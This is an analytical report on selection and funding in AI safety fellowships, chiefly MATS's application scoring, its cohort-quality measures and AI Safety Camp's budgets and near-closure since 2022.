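- Score = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

An applicant might score 3 for research, with adjacent relevance, 4 for machine learning, 3 for software, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Research then counts as 3 × 0.85, or 2.55, and technical execution is 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4, or 3.3. The overall score is 0.50 × 2.55 + 0.35 × 3.3 + 0.15 × 3, or 2.88, which is comfortably above the average of about 2.5 for people who reached mentors.

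The relevance multiplier makes an applicant's score depend partly on which mentors the program can afford. The same applicant would score 3.11 with directly relevant experience. If the organiser had to drop the only stream that matched that experience, and the applicant turned to a neighbouring field, the score would fall to 2.88 without any change in ability.

MATS chose the weights by judgment. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tests them by finding the weights that best predict whether mentors ranked an applicant. Research gets 57% of the total, mathematics 23%, software 15% and soft skills 5%. Machine learning gets 0%, compared with 17.5% in MATS's score. Under these weights, the applicant above would score 2.51 instead of 2.88.

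Mentors may still care about machine learning, because the test covers only 480 people who had already reached mentors, of whom mentors ranked 65. An applicant with a high machine learning score could reach that stage with weaker research skills, and this alone could make machine learning look useless or even harmful. Giving all five skills the same weight predicts mentors' choices as well as MATS's weights do, and the fitted weights do only slightly better, so the exact weights don't matter much.

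### What central review saves mentors and takes from them

Before Summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. In Winter 2023-24, MATS could afford coding tests for only 20-32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor planned to use coding interviews, then learned that MATS wanted them only when really necessary, and none took place.

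Central review meant mentors didn't have to read applications from 1,187 people who had passed the first screen. If each of them had applied to three streams and each application had taken ten minutes to read, the reading would have taken about 590 hours, or roughly six hours for each of the 100 mentors. That is about half the minimum time a mentor spends meeting one fellow during the program.

Staging the application can also save applicants time. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), written by a fellow who joined the OpenAI stream in autumn 2026, reports spending 35 to 40 hours on the application. The first form took only two of those hours, while essays for nine streams took 20 to 25. The fellow had about a week to do the central tests and write the essays. For Winter 2027, MATS asks empirical applicants to take the central assessments first, and only those who advance write for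 particular streams.

In exchange, mentors lose some control over whom they choose, because they never see most of the people the score rules out. Mentors in different fields also look for different skills. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight streams value software and soft skills.

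Suppose a second applicant has the same grades as the first except for 2 in machine learning and 4 in mathematics. The second applicant scores 2.67 instead of 2.88, but an interpretability mentor might well prefer them. If the cut-off were 2.8, that mentor would see only the first applicant. For Winter 2027, MATS gives central assessments only in the empirical track; applicants who advance in other tracks go straight to choosing streams.

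MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures how well the score predicts mentors' choices, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't, with ties counting as half. A score that predicts no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

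The AUC is 0.823 for everyone who chose the empirical track, but 0.678 among those who reached mentors. The higher figure overstates how well the score predicts mentors' rankings, because applicants with low scores usually never reached mentors and so couldn't be ranked. The lower figure probably understates it a little, because it leaves out most of the weakest applicants, who would have been the easiest to tell apart from the strongest. Neither figure measures whether a high score or a mentor's ranking leads to good research during the fellowship.

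The next table divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked | Ranked, among those who reached mentors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16.4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 29.7% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 57.9% | 8.4% | 15% |
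| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Mentors clearly preferred high scorers, but they also ranked about one in ten of the people they saw from the second and middle fifths. At the same rates, they would have ranked about 80 more low scorers among the roughly 890 people they never saw. The real number is probably lower, since some of the low scorers who reached mentors had something else in their favour.

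MATS sent some people to mentors despite their scores. Mentors ranked 5 of the 14 people it advanced because of a coding test, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. They also ranked 11% of 118 others whom MATS added to their lists. Nanda's stream had its own selection process, and 8 of 14 trainees who had failed the central stage were still ranked, mostly through that process. If these groups don't overlap, they included about 26 of the 189 ranked applicants, or one in seven. An organiser who raises the cut-off in response to a smaller budget should therefore keep a few routes like these open.

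Central review doesn't seem to have changed how men and women fare. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard in Summer 2026, counting only people who gave their gender. In Winter 2026, the figures were 9.3% and 10.2%. Only 30 women met the standard in the summer, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

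### Applicants who try again

About 26% of Summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares how often mentors ranked returning applicants and first-timers. The figures for applicants who reached mentors cover only the empirical track.

| Group | Returning applicants ranked | First-timers ranked | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
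| All applicants | 15.2% | 6.2% | 2.4 |
| Reached mentors | 25.9% | 14.6% | 1.8 |

The table doesn't support the unnamed author's conclusion that most of the advantage comes from the early stages and that mentors don't see returning applicants very differently. The ratio narrows from 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference in percentage points grows from 9.0 to 11.3. Among people who reached mentors, the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, at 21.1-31.4% for returning applicants and 11.8-17.9% for first-timers.

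The score can't explain much of the remaining gap, since among those who reached mentors, returning applicants averaged 2.51 and first-timers 2.44. Mentors may have noticed that returning applicants understood the field better or wrote better stream applications, and some may have remembered a candidate from an earlier round.

None of this shows that applying twice makes someone a better candidate, because people who came close the first time are more likely to try again. MATS's form records only whether someone has applied before. If it also recorded when they applied and how far they got, an organiser could find out how applicants whom mentors had ranked but the programme had no place for did in the next round.

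A funding cut does less harm to the program if unsuccessful applicants reapply, because it delays some good fellows instead of losing them. But many don't reapply. More than half of the unsuccessful applicants for Winter 2026 did not apply for Summer 2026, the next cohort, even if we assume that every returning applicant in Summer had applied for Winter.

A good rejection letter might lead more rejected applicants to reapply. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reviews letters from about 20 organisations. Nearly all of them encourage people to reapply, but many send near misses the same letter as everyone else. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, instead has seven versions of its letter, and Lateral Workshop tells its top rejected applicants that they came close. The author collected the letters from colleagues and by asking organisations, so they may not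 be typical, and nobody seems to have tested whether a better letter leads more people to reapply. Still, an organiser who rejected someone only because a grant was smaller than expected has good reason to tell them that.

### Comparing programs

Acceptance rates vary widely between fellowships. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants and has cohorts of about 25, which implies roughly 800 applications. *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) reports that a three-month program in Cape Town accepted about 1% of applicants. It had 10 fellows, which implies about 1,000 applications.

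SPAR accepted around 18% of applicants in one recent cohort, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025). A part-time, remote place at SPAR presumably costs far less than a place at MATS, and a program with cheap places can accept a larger share of applicants on a small budget. Yeedrag's case also shows that a published rate may not closely match the decisions behind it. SPAR first sent yeedrag a rejection from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised to hear this, and yeedrag got a place after contacting Kairos, which runs SPAR.

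The same people apply to many programs, so low acceptance rates at several of them don't mean that only a few percent of applicants get into the field. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a fellow who joined MATS in autumn 2026 after rejections from Astra, OpenAI's fellowship, and eight of the nine MATS streams on their list.

Suppose 500 people apply to the same four programs, each with 25 places. Every program has an acceptance rate of 5%, but if no one takes two places, 100 people get in, or 20% of the applicants. If a shared funder then closes one program, only 75 people get in, or 15%. The other three programs still have 500 applicants for 25 places each, so their acceptance rates stay at 5%.

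## Judging whether the quality of applicants and fellows has changed

Quality can change among applicants, among admitted fellows, or in the research fellows produce. Uncertain funding could raise one while lowering another. Strong candidates may not apply to a program that might not run. A smaller budget makes mentors choosier, which could raise the average quality of fellows. Fellows with no money for an extension may publish less, however good they are.

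The acceptance rate doesn't measure the quality of applicants or fellows. Suppose 500 people apply for 50 places, an acceptance rate of 10%. If another 500 apply, the rate falls to 5%, however good they are. If none of them is good enough for a place, the program admits the same 50 people and gets the same research. If they are excellent, the program admits better fellows.

Kidd cited MATS's acceptance rate to defend its standards in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post from late 2025. The rate fell from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025, or to about 7% counting only completed applications. A reader objected that you can't infer fellows' quality from the rate without further assumptions, and Kidd replied that it wasn't meant as evidence on its own.

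### Who applies

Most of what outsiders know about the applicants themselves concerns their education. The last column below is the remainder after adding up the education levels MATS reports.

| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Unaccounted for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 2% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 2% |
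| Summer 2025 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 2% |
| Winter 2026 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Summer 2026 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 25% |

The doctoral share of applicants rose for four cohorts and then fell from 28% to 8% in a single round. The number of doctoral applicants fell from about 360 to about 180, while total applications grew by 71%. A changed application form is a much more likely explanation than a sudden loss of interest among people with doctorates, especially as a quarter of the Summer 2026 applicants aren't recorded at any education level. The true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them belong in the doctoral column, to 33%, if all of them do, so it may have risen or fallen. Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about quality, since a doctorate in a distant field may matter less to a mentor than a year of relevant research.

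### How mentors rate the fellows

Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* averages the four into one score out of ten.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean | Middle half of scores | Scored 8 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 | 22% |
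| Winter 2024-25 (7.0) | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 | 40% |

The mean scores barely change, but the share of fellows scoring 8 or more nearly doubles between Summer 2024 and Winter 2026. Many fellows score close to 8, so a small change in scores can produce a large change in that share. The 22% given for Summer 2024 is also doubtful. If the top quarter of fellows in that cohort scored above 8.12, at least 25% must have scored 8 or more.

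The quartiles suggest a standard deviation of a little over one point, so the margin of error on the difference between the Summer 2024 and Winter 2026 means is about 0.34, slightly more than the actual difference of 0.32. The rise from Summer 2025 to Winter 2026 is slightly larger, at 0.36, and the Summer 2025 scores were less spread out, so chance alone is less likely to explain it.

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that quality held steady or improved a little. MATS points out that holding quality steady while cohorts grow is a kind of improvement, but these four cohorts didn't grow much.

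Scores would also stay steady if mentors graded fellows against each other. Suppose a mentor gives the best fellow in a stream a 9, a typical one a 7 and the weakest a 5. If next year's fellows are all better and the mentor grades the same way, the average is still 7. The mentors also change from one cohort to the next. According to Kidd, MATS took 27% of prospective mentors for Winter 2026, compared with all of them in Summer 2022, and mentors chosen more selectively may grade more harshly.

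MATS could account for changes in its mentors by comparing only the scores given by people who mentored in both cohorts. To find out whether mentors grade fellows relative to their cohort, it would need to give reviewers research from several cohorts without telling them which cohort each piece came from.

The average also hides which skills changed. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis to find the single weighted sum of the four ratings that captures the most variation. That sum would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. It actually captures 60% to 69%, with all four ratings contributing about equally. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate the fellow higher on everything, including commitment to the mission.

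A second component accounts for another 21% to 23%, so the ratings reflect more than general approval. MATS warns against reading much into this component because the samples are small. Still, a cohort's average rating could stay the same even if the cohort got better at running experiments and worse at explaining why they matter.

### How little applications predict

If applications predicted performance well, an organiser could judge a cohort before it started. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests this by fitting a regression to each cohort. The predictors are a coding test, education, counts of skills at three levels of experience and, for the two later cohorts, four scores from human reviewers. The analysis measures fit with R², the share of the variation in mentors' scores that the predictors account for.

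A regression with many predictors and few people will always fit a little by chance. Nine predictors made of random numbers would account for about 14% of the variation among 67 fellows. The last column below shows the figures after the standard adjustment for this.

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | Adjusted R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024-25 | 57 | 5 | 8% | about 0% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 23% |
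| Winter 2026 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 12% |

MATS writes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, which is true of the adjusted figures but not of MATS's own figures. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists only 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts, which would make those estimates even less reliable.

Human reviewers' scores seem to be the most useful part of an application. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* finds that the reviewers' four scores account for 16% of the variation in Summer 2025 and 18% in Winter 2026. Counts of skills that a language model extracted from the same applications account for 5% and 6%, barely more than expected by chance. This comparison isn't a fair test of the 2026 process, which turns such evidence into much more detailed scores.

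MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having a referee from an AI safety organisation did not help predict mentor evaluations once the reviewers' scores were known, though the comparison included only 59 fellows.

Applications can be weak predictors in other fields too. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied people training as both physicians and scientists, and found that measures available at application didn't predict who went on to a research-oriented workplace. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an established researcher recalls applying twice for OpenAI internships and being rejected both times without an interview. A fellow's performance also depends on the project and on getting along with the mentor, which no application form can capture.

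### The coding test and the people nobody observes

The coding test is the clearest example of a measure that predicts admission but not performance. Applicants for three cohorts took the same commercial test from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their results with admission, using the AUC, and with mentors' later scores, using a rank correlation. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everyone in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

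| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' scores | Fellows in the correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024-25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Pooling the three correlations gives about −0.09 (95% interval roughly −0.24 to 0.06), so among people MATS admitted, a high coding score was at best a very weak sign of a good fellow. In its analysis, MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

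Coding ability may still be useful, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. In an invented example, eight people take a test, and a fellowship with unlimited places admits them all. Both columns are ranks, with 8 the best.

| Person | Test | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
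| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 7 |
| F | 6 | 3 |
| G | 7 | 6 |
| H | 8 | 8 |

The rank correlation across all eight is 0.76, so the test is good. If the program has money for only four places and admits E, F, G and H, the correlation among those four is 0.40. The test is just as good, but the organiser can no longer see that most of the low scorers would have done badly. A tighter budget makes this worse, because the organiser observes a narrower range of people.

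Programs also admit people for more than one reason, which can eliminate or even reverse the correlation between a skill and performance among fellows. A weak coder who gets into MATS has usually impressed someone in another way, perhaps with original research, and that strength also helps during the fellowship. Fellows who code poorly may therefore do as well as those who code well, even if coding skill helps everyone.

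In Summer 2026, MATS compared its application score with applicants' scores on a five-hour engineering test that it hadn't designed. Applicants to the megastream took the test. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the two scores among the 87 who completed it, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several stages of selection.

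The standard correction for restricted range assumes a straight-line relationship and selection on the score alone. If r is the correlation among the people observed, and u is how many times as spread out the scores are in the whole pool, the corrected correlation is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). If the full pool's scores were twice as spread out, 0.05 would become 0.10, which is still very weak, but the upper end of the interval, 0.26, would become 0.47, which would make the score quite useful. The sample of 87 people, all of whom had done well, is too small to tell which is closer to the truth.

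### Publications, research plans and jobs

Publications are closer than a mentor's opinion to what funders want, but they take time to appear. The next table combines fellows who stopped after the main program with those who stayed for an extension. MATS assigns repeat participants to their latest cohort.

| Cohort | Fellows tracked | Published at least once | Share who had an extension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
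| Summer 2024 | 75 | 76% | 44% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 73 | 77% | 63% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 59% | 78% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% | – |

The 14% reflects how recent the Winter 2026 cohort was. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* estimates that these fellows had had about six months to publish, compared with two years for Summer 2024. Citations take even longer to build up. A fair comparison would count what each cohort had published at the same point, such as 18 months after it started.

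Publications also depend on how long fellows get paid. Of the Summer 2024 fellows, 94% of those with an extension published something, compared with 62% of those without one. Some of that gap exists because MATS chose the more promising fellows for extensions, but extra months help any fellow finish a paper. If money for extensions ran out, publications would probably fall even if the fellows were just as good.

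Publication rates also depend on what counts as a publication. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey, 68% of alumni had published work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). The most common kind was a LessWrong forum post, which 45% had written.

Fellows' research plans are available sooner, and MATS has reviewers grade them. But MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that the grades correlate only weakly with mentors' scores, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the last three rated cohorts, and hardly at all with publishing. The reviewers may value different things than mentors do, or the grades may be mostly noise. MATS also changed the grading scale for Winter 2026, so the average went from about 80 to 2.8. To detect a change in quality, an organiser has to keep at least one measure the same.

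Alumni jobs are no easier to interpret. MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, mostly from people who were doing well or still in touch. It reports that 94% of the 18 respondents from the Summer 2025 extension were at AI safety organisations and 100% were at leading AI companies. These categories must overlap, and Kidd estimated at about the same time that only 22% of alumni did safety work at for-profit companies.

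Even accurate job figures would partly measure employers' demand for staff. Kidd says leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and a company that is hiring quickly may take people it would have turned down before. Thirty respondents also said MATS had strengthened their résumés, and that advantage grows with the program's reputation whether or not the fellows improve.

### The dispute over MATS's standard

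In the same comments, Kidd wrote that "the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now". Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the median participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

Kidd disagreed about the half, and said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently increased. But the published average mentor rating rose from 7.20 to 7.34 and then fell to 7.16 over the three cohorts that had finished by then, although ratings of technical skill alone, or ratings from before 2024, may have risen. Coding scores may well have gone up, but they don't predict how mentors rate a fellow.

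Habryka's evidence is weaker still, because it consists of impressions from conversations. Simon Lermen, a fellow in both Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, guessed that quality had gone down slightly, but he remembered more very incompetent people in the earlier cohort. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, he wrote that people intensely focused on existential risk were the exception in both cohorts. He had met some people in Summer 2025 who had seemingly never thought about the risk, though most were very concerned.

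Habryka and Kidd disagree over the facts but largely agree about what has changed. Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted machine learning skill and little else. Kidd said this was basically right and called it a feature. MATS's mentors increasingly want people who can carry out research, and Kidd said most of the technical mentors Habryka admires seem to think strategic judgment can come later, on the job. Habryka accepts that it often can, but is very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care much about the danger. He also thinks large employers, who need many capable engineers, pull the program away from training people who could lead.

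Habryka also argues that as a fellowship becomes a route to well-paid jobs, it attracts people who are good at looking like what selectors want, which makes every signal of applicant quality less reliable. On this view, a falling acceptance rate is a warning sign. Kidd replied that MATS doesn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards. That doesn't fully answer the worry, because applicants can learn to present themselves well without pressuring anyone.

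Some of the figures seem to support Habryka. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks from mentors for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. However, selection alone could produce this pattern if MATS admitted some people mainly for their coding and others mainly for their commitment. In earlier comments on the account by Rocket and colleagues, MATS described fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk as generally very high.

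Critics also disagree about what MATS should look for instead. One mentor cared less about whether fellows worry about existential risk than whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works, and found most projects at a recent poster session shallow. Jeremy, a commenter, accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd said this referred to two people, and that expert advisors and feedback from past fellows had informed a difficult decision. Jeremy still disagreed with MATS's priorities, but called MATS the best-run organisation they had come across.

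Strategic understanding could have declined even if MATS hadn't lowered its standards. Another commenter pointed out that the earliest cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and most of them have since taken part. Kidd also thinks the number of fellows with a gift for theory has risen, although their share seems to have fallen. For example, if 20 of 60 fellows have this gift one year and 28 of 100 have it a few years later, the share drops from 33% to 28%, but the field gains eight more of them per cohort.

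The average score for each of the four ratings would help settle the factual question. MATS collects separate ratings for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment, but its comparison of cohorts gives only the combined score. Lermen proposed a short test without internet access, with questions such as why a system trained by trial and error might seek power. If MATS gave every cohort the same test, it could measure strategic understanding without relying on mentors who may not be looking for it.

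Funding came up once in this exchange, after Kidd said that few people had attended MATS's strategy workshops and reading groups. A reader suggested that fellows had to spend their time competing for extension funding. Kidd answered that 75% of fellows in the latest program had got an extension, so the pressure might not be great. The reader asked how many had applied, which matters because fellows who expect to be turned down may not apply. If the reader is right, uncertain funding could push fellows towards quick, presentable results even when the program admits the same people.

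### What would reveal an effect of funding

To detect an effect of funding on quality, researchers would need the same measures for securely and insecurely funded cohorts, and would have to account for growth and rising public interest in AI. No published data meet this standard.

MATS's mentor scores come closest to showing whether secure funding improved the quality of fellows. Winter 2026 was the first cohort that MATS recruited entirely after winning its two-year grant. Its fellows averaged 7.52, compared with 7.22 for the three earlier cohorts combined, as one would expect if secure funding attracted better people. But MATS also introduced partial central review for that cohort, the mentors were different, and there is only one such cohort. The analysis came too early to include scores for Summer 2026, and MATS had changed its selection process again by that cohort.

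The effect could also be too small to see. Suppose a funding cut reduces a cohort from 120 places to 80, and the organiser keeps the people with the best applications. If application scores correlate at 0.4 with performance, about what the human reviewers achieved, the average mentor score would rise by roughly 0.24, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.3 for comparing cohorts of those sizes. If the cut also deterred a few strong applicants, the two effects could cancel out.

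Comparing several programs over the same period would be more informative. Suppose one fellowship keeps its funding and its average research score rises from 7.0 to 7.4, while another loses its funding and its score rises from 7.0 to 7.1. Growing interest in AI should affect both, so the estimated effect of losing funding is 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.3. The same reviewers would have to grade both programs' research without knowing which program produced it. The programs should also be similar at the start, which rules out comparing MATS with AI Safety Camp, where the entry bar is lower.

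Kidd has suggested a study that follows people from several programs over time to compare the programs. It could also compare funding conditions if each program recorded whether its money was certain when it made each offer.

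## Shrinking, postponing or cancelling a cohort

If a grant is smaller than expected or doesn't arrive, the organiser can admit fewer people, spend less on each of them, postpone the cohort or cancel it. AI Safety Camp has faced this choice repeatedly since 2022 and has published its budgets, its appeals to donors and the size of each cohort.

### How AI Safety Camp nearly closed

The camp began in 2018 as a ten-day retreat for 20 people on Gran Canaria and moved online in 2020. Most editions now run from January to April.

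AI Safety Camp's money troubles began with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and major source of AI safety grants that collapsed in November 2022. The camp had received some of that money, and it froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. Its seventh edition had taken place near Prague the month before the collapse. In its figures for each edition, the camp notes that because of FTX, it didn't pay the stipends it had committed to.

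In June 2023, the camp froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund earmarked for stipends, so participants received $93,600.

Less than two weeks into the ninth edition, on January 24, 2024, Ellen and Linsefors (2024) warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they wouldn't run a tenth edition without funding, because they couldn't afford to. Five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, which would return the money unless offers reached $28,000. That amount would have paid only for a minimal edition, in which the organisers helped teams get started and then left them to work on their own. Ellen later said that the camp had asked Manifund for two more weeks to reach the threshold.

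When the ninth edition ended that April, Linsefors announced that the camp had just enough money to pay two organisers for one more edition. Donors eventually gave $65,500 on Manifund for the tenth edition. Including other private donations and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the camp raised about $103,000 in a year. The tenth edition cost $189,000, so some of the money must have come from elsewhere. Ellen reported finding funds for the organisers' back pay and the next round of salaries, but didn't name the source. Some of the frozen FTX money may have become available, though that is a guess.

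Donors gave $45,115 on Manifund for the eleventh AI Safety Camp. The camp ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*.

Fundraising for the twelfth edition also started slowly. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for at least $20,000 on Manifund and had raised nothing there with 41 days left. But AI Safety Camp told donors on another site that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match up to $110,000 in gifts. It later said in another appeal that $50,000 of the match was left, which implies that donors had given about $60,000. With the match, that makes $120,000, just short of the $126,000 the camp wanted for basic costs.

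The twelfth edition seems to be going ahead. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists its team applications as open from November 13 to 29, 2026, nearly three years after the warning.

| Edition | Team members | Projects | Organisers | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sixth, 2022 | 45 | 13 | 4 | $85,000 received, partly for the seventh |
| Eighth, 2023 | 65 | 16 | 3 | $30,750 in stipends |
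| Ninth, 2024 | 122 | 29 | 2 | $93,600 in stipends, no salaries at the time |
| Tenth, 2025 | 156 | 31 | 3 | $76,000 in stipends, $110,000 in salaries |
| Eleventh, 2026 | – | 27 | – | $45,115 raised on Manifund |

The camp more than tripled in size between 2022 and 2025 while its funding became less secure. A program with MATS's costs per place couldn't have done this.

### Project leads instead of well-known mentors

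Since its eighth edition, AI Safety Camp has built its teams around project leads. Someone with an idea applies to lead a project, and the organisers comment on the plan and help improve it. The camp then advertises the accepted projects. Each lead writes questions for applicants, interviews them and picks a team. Leads must have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier fellowship, and must work on the project themselves.

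This means the camp doesn't have to compete for the well-known researchers who mentor at MATS or Astra. The camp admitted 31 of the 51 people who applied to lead a project in its tenth edition, and at least nine of the 31 were alumni. This arrangement also moves much of the selection work from staff to project leads, though the organisers still comment on every proposal, which Linsefors calls the biggest bottleneck.

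The number of places therefore depends more on the number of good proposals than on the camp's funding. The camp accepted 37% of team applicants in its eighth edition. In the ninth, it had no money for salaries but accepted 65%, because it had nearly twice as many projects and only about 10% more applicants. The rate fell to 41% in the tenth, when applications rose sharply to 418. A cut at MATS would normally lower the acceptance rate.

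Participants didn't seem to mind the smaller staff. They rated their likelihood of recommending the camp at an average of 8.3 out of 10 after the ninth edition, up from 7.6 after the eighth. But only 44 people filled in the form, and people who drop out of a struggling project may be less likely to answer. Five of the ninth edition's projects were cancelled around the start or later.

Ellen has blamed low budgets for weak editions, naming the third and fourth as the worst. The camp's figures only partly support this. It raised more than planned for the third edition and $40,014 of a planned $40,253 for the fourth. It spent only $11,162 of the money for the fourth, because the pandemic forced that edition online. But the third edition's planned budget left out pay for organisers, and Ellen says he was burned out that year. Unpaid work may have done more harm than a shortage of money for the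 event.

### The argument over the entry bar

Thomas Kwa, commenting on Ellen and Linsefors's warning, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. He argued that the best newcomers now go to MATS, Astra or straight to AI companies, and pointed out that only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later. A former participant who had donated €5,000 replied that the list contained only eight papers, going back to 2018, so the publication rate had barely changed.

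Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants are less talented on average than those at MATS, and said this was deliberate. MATS can't take everyone worth training, and some people can't leave a job or a degree for three months. She argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that selection never misses anyone good. She cited the fact that some camp participants later get into MATS as evidence that selection does miss people.

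That is a good argument against assuming the camp is useless, but a funder can accept that selection is imperfect and still say no if it thinks the same money would find or train more good researchers elsewhere. Arb Research, which the camp hired to assess its impact, made a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new AI safety researcher. At that price, the $189,000 spent on the tenth edition would have produced between 6 and 16 new researchers out of nearly 190 people. Kwa objected that the camp had commissioned the study, and that the number of researchers is a poor measure of the value of their research, since a few people produce most of it.

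The low bar applies to projects as well as people. Linsefors said she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a plausible account of how it could help, and no large risk of doing harm. She thinks participants are adults who can decide for themselves what is worth their time. Chris Leong, a former project lead who thinks highly of the camp, wanted more filtering because newcomers are least able to tell a good project from a bad one. This seems right to me, because someone who already knew which projects were promising would need the camp less.

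### Whether funders declined on merit

At least one funder did judge the camp on quality. Oliver Habryka assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant. He had been happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but almost none of the new research directions or leads excited him, and he thought the leads were much worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

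When donors asked about this, Linsefors pointed out that Habryka was one person and that he changed his mind at the same time as AI safety funding dropped sharply. She also suspected that the switch to project leads had made him pay more attention to the projects. Ellen, also answering donors, reported in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund said it had refused a main grant because money was tighter and about 100 projects were competing.

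The two explanations are compatible. When money is scarce, funders raise their standards, and programs they were only mildly keen on lose their grants first, even if those programs are as good as before. Habryka's comment rules out a lack of money as the only reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's later offer to match $110,000 makes it unlikely that funders generally considered the camp a poor use of money.

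The camp may also have lost donations because it hosts both technical research and projects that aim to stop or slow AI development, and some donors want to support only one of these. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 but said he was hesitant about the projects on stopping AI. A commenter on the forum copy of the eleventh edition's appeal suggested letting donors choose which kind to fund. Ellen answered that organisers spend more than half their time on communication and logistics that all the teams share, and that splitting the fundraising could set people against each other. Earmarked gifts may bring a mixed program more money but still leave its shared staff unpaid, as happened in the ninth edition.

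### What the eleventh edition's budget protected

In December 2024, AI Safety Camp told donors what it would do at four levels of funding. It expected to have at least $21,000 left over from earlier editions, and the two lowest budgets depended on that money.

| Raised | Projects | What the money would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15,000 | 10 | No full edition; two organisers on $18,000 each support some projects |
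| $40,000 | 25 | A full edition; two organisers on $30,500 each |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organiser |
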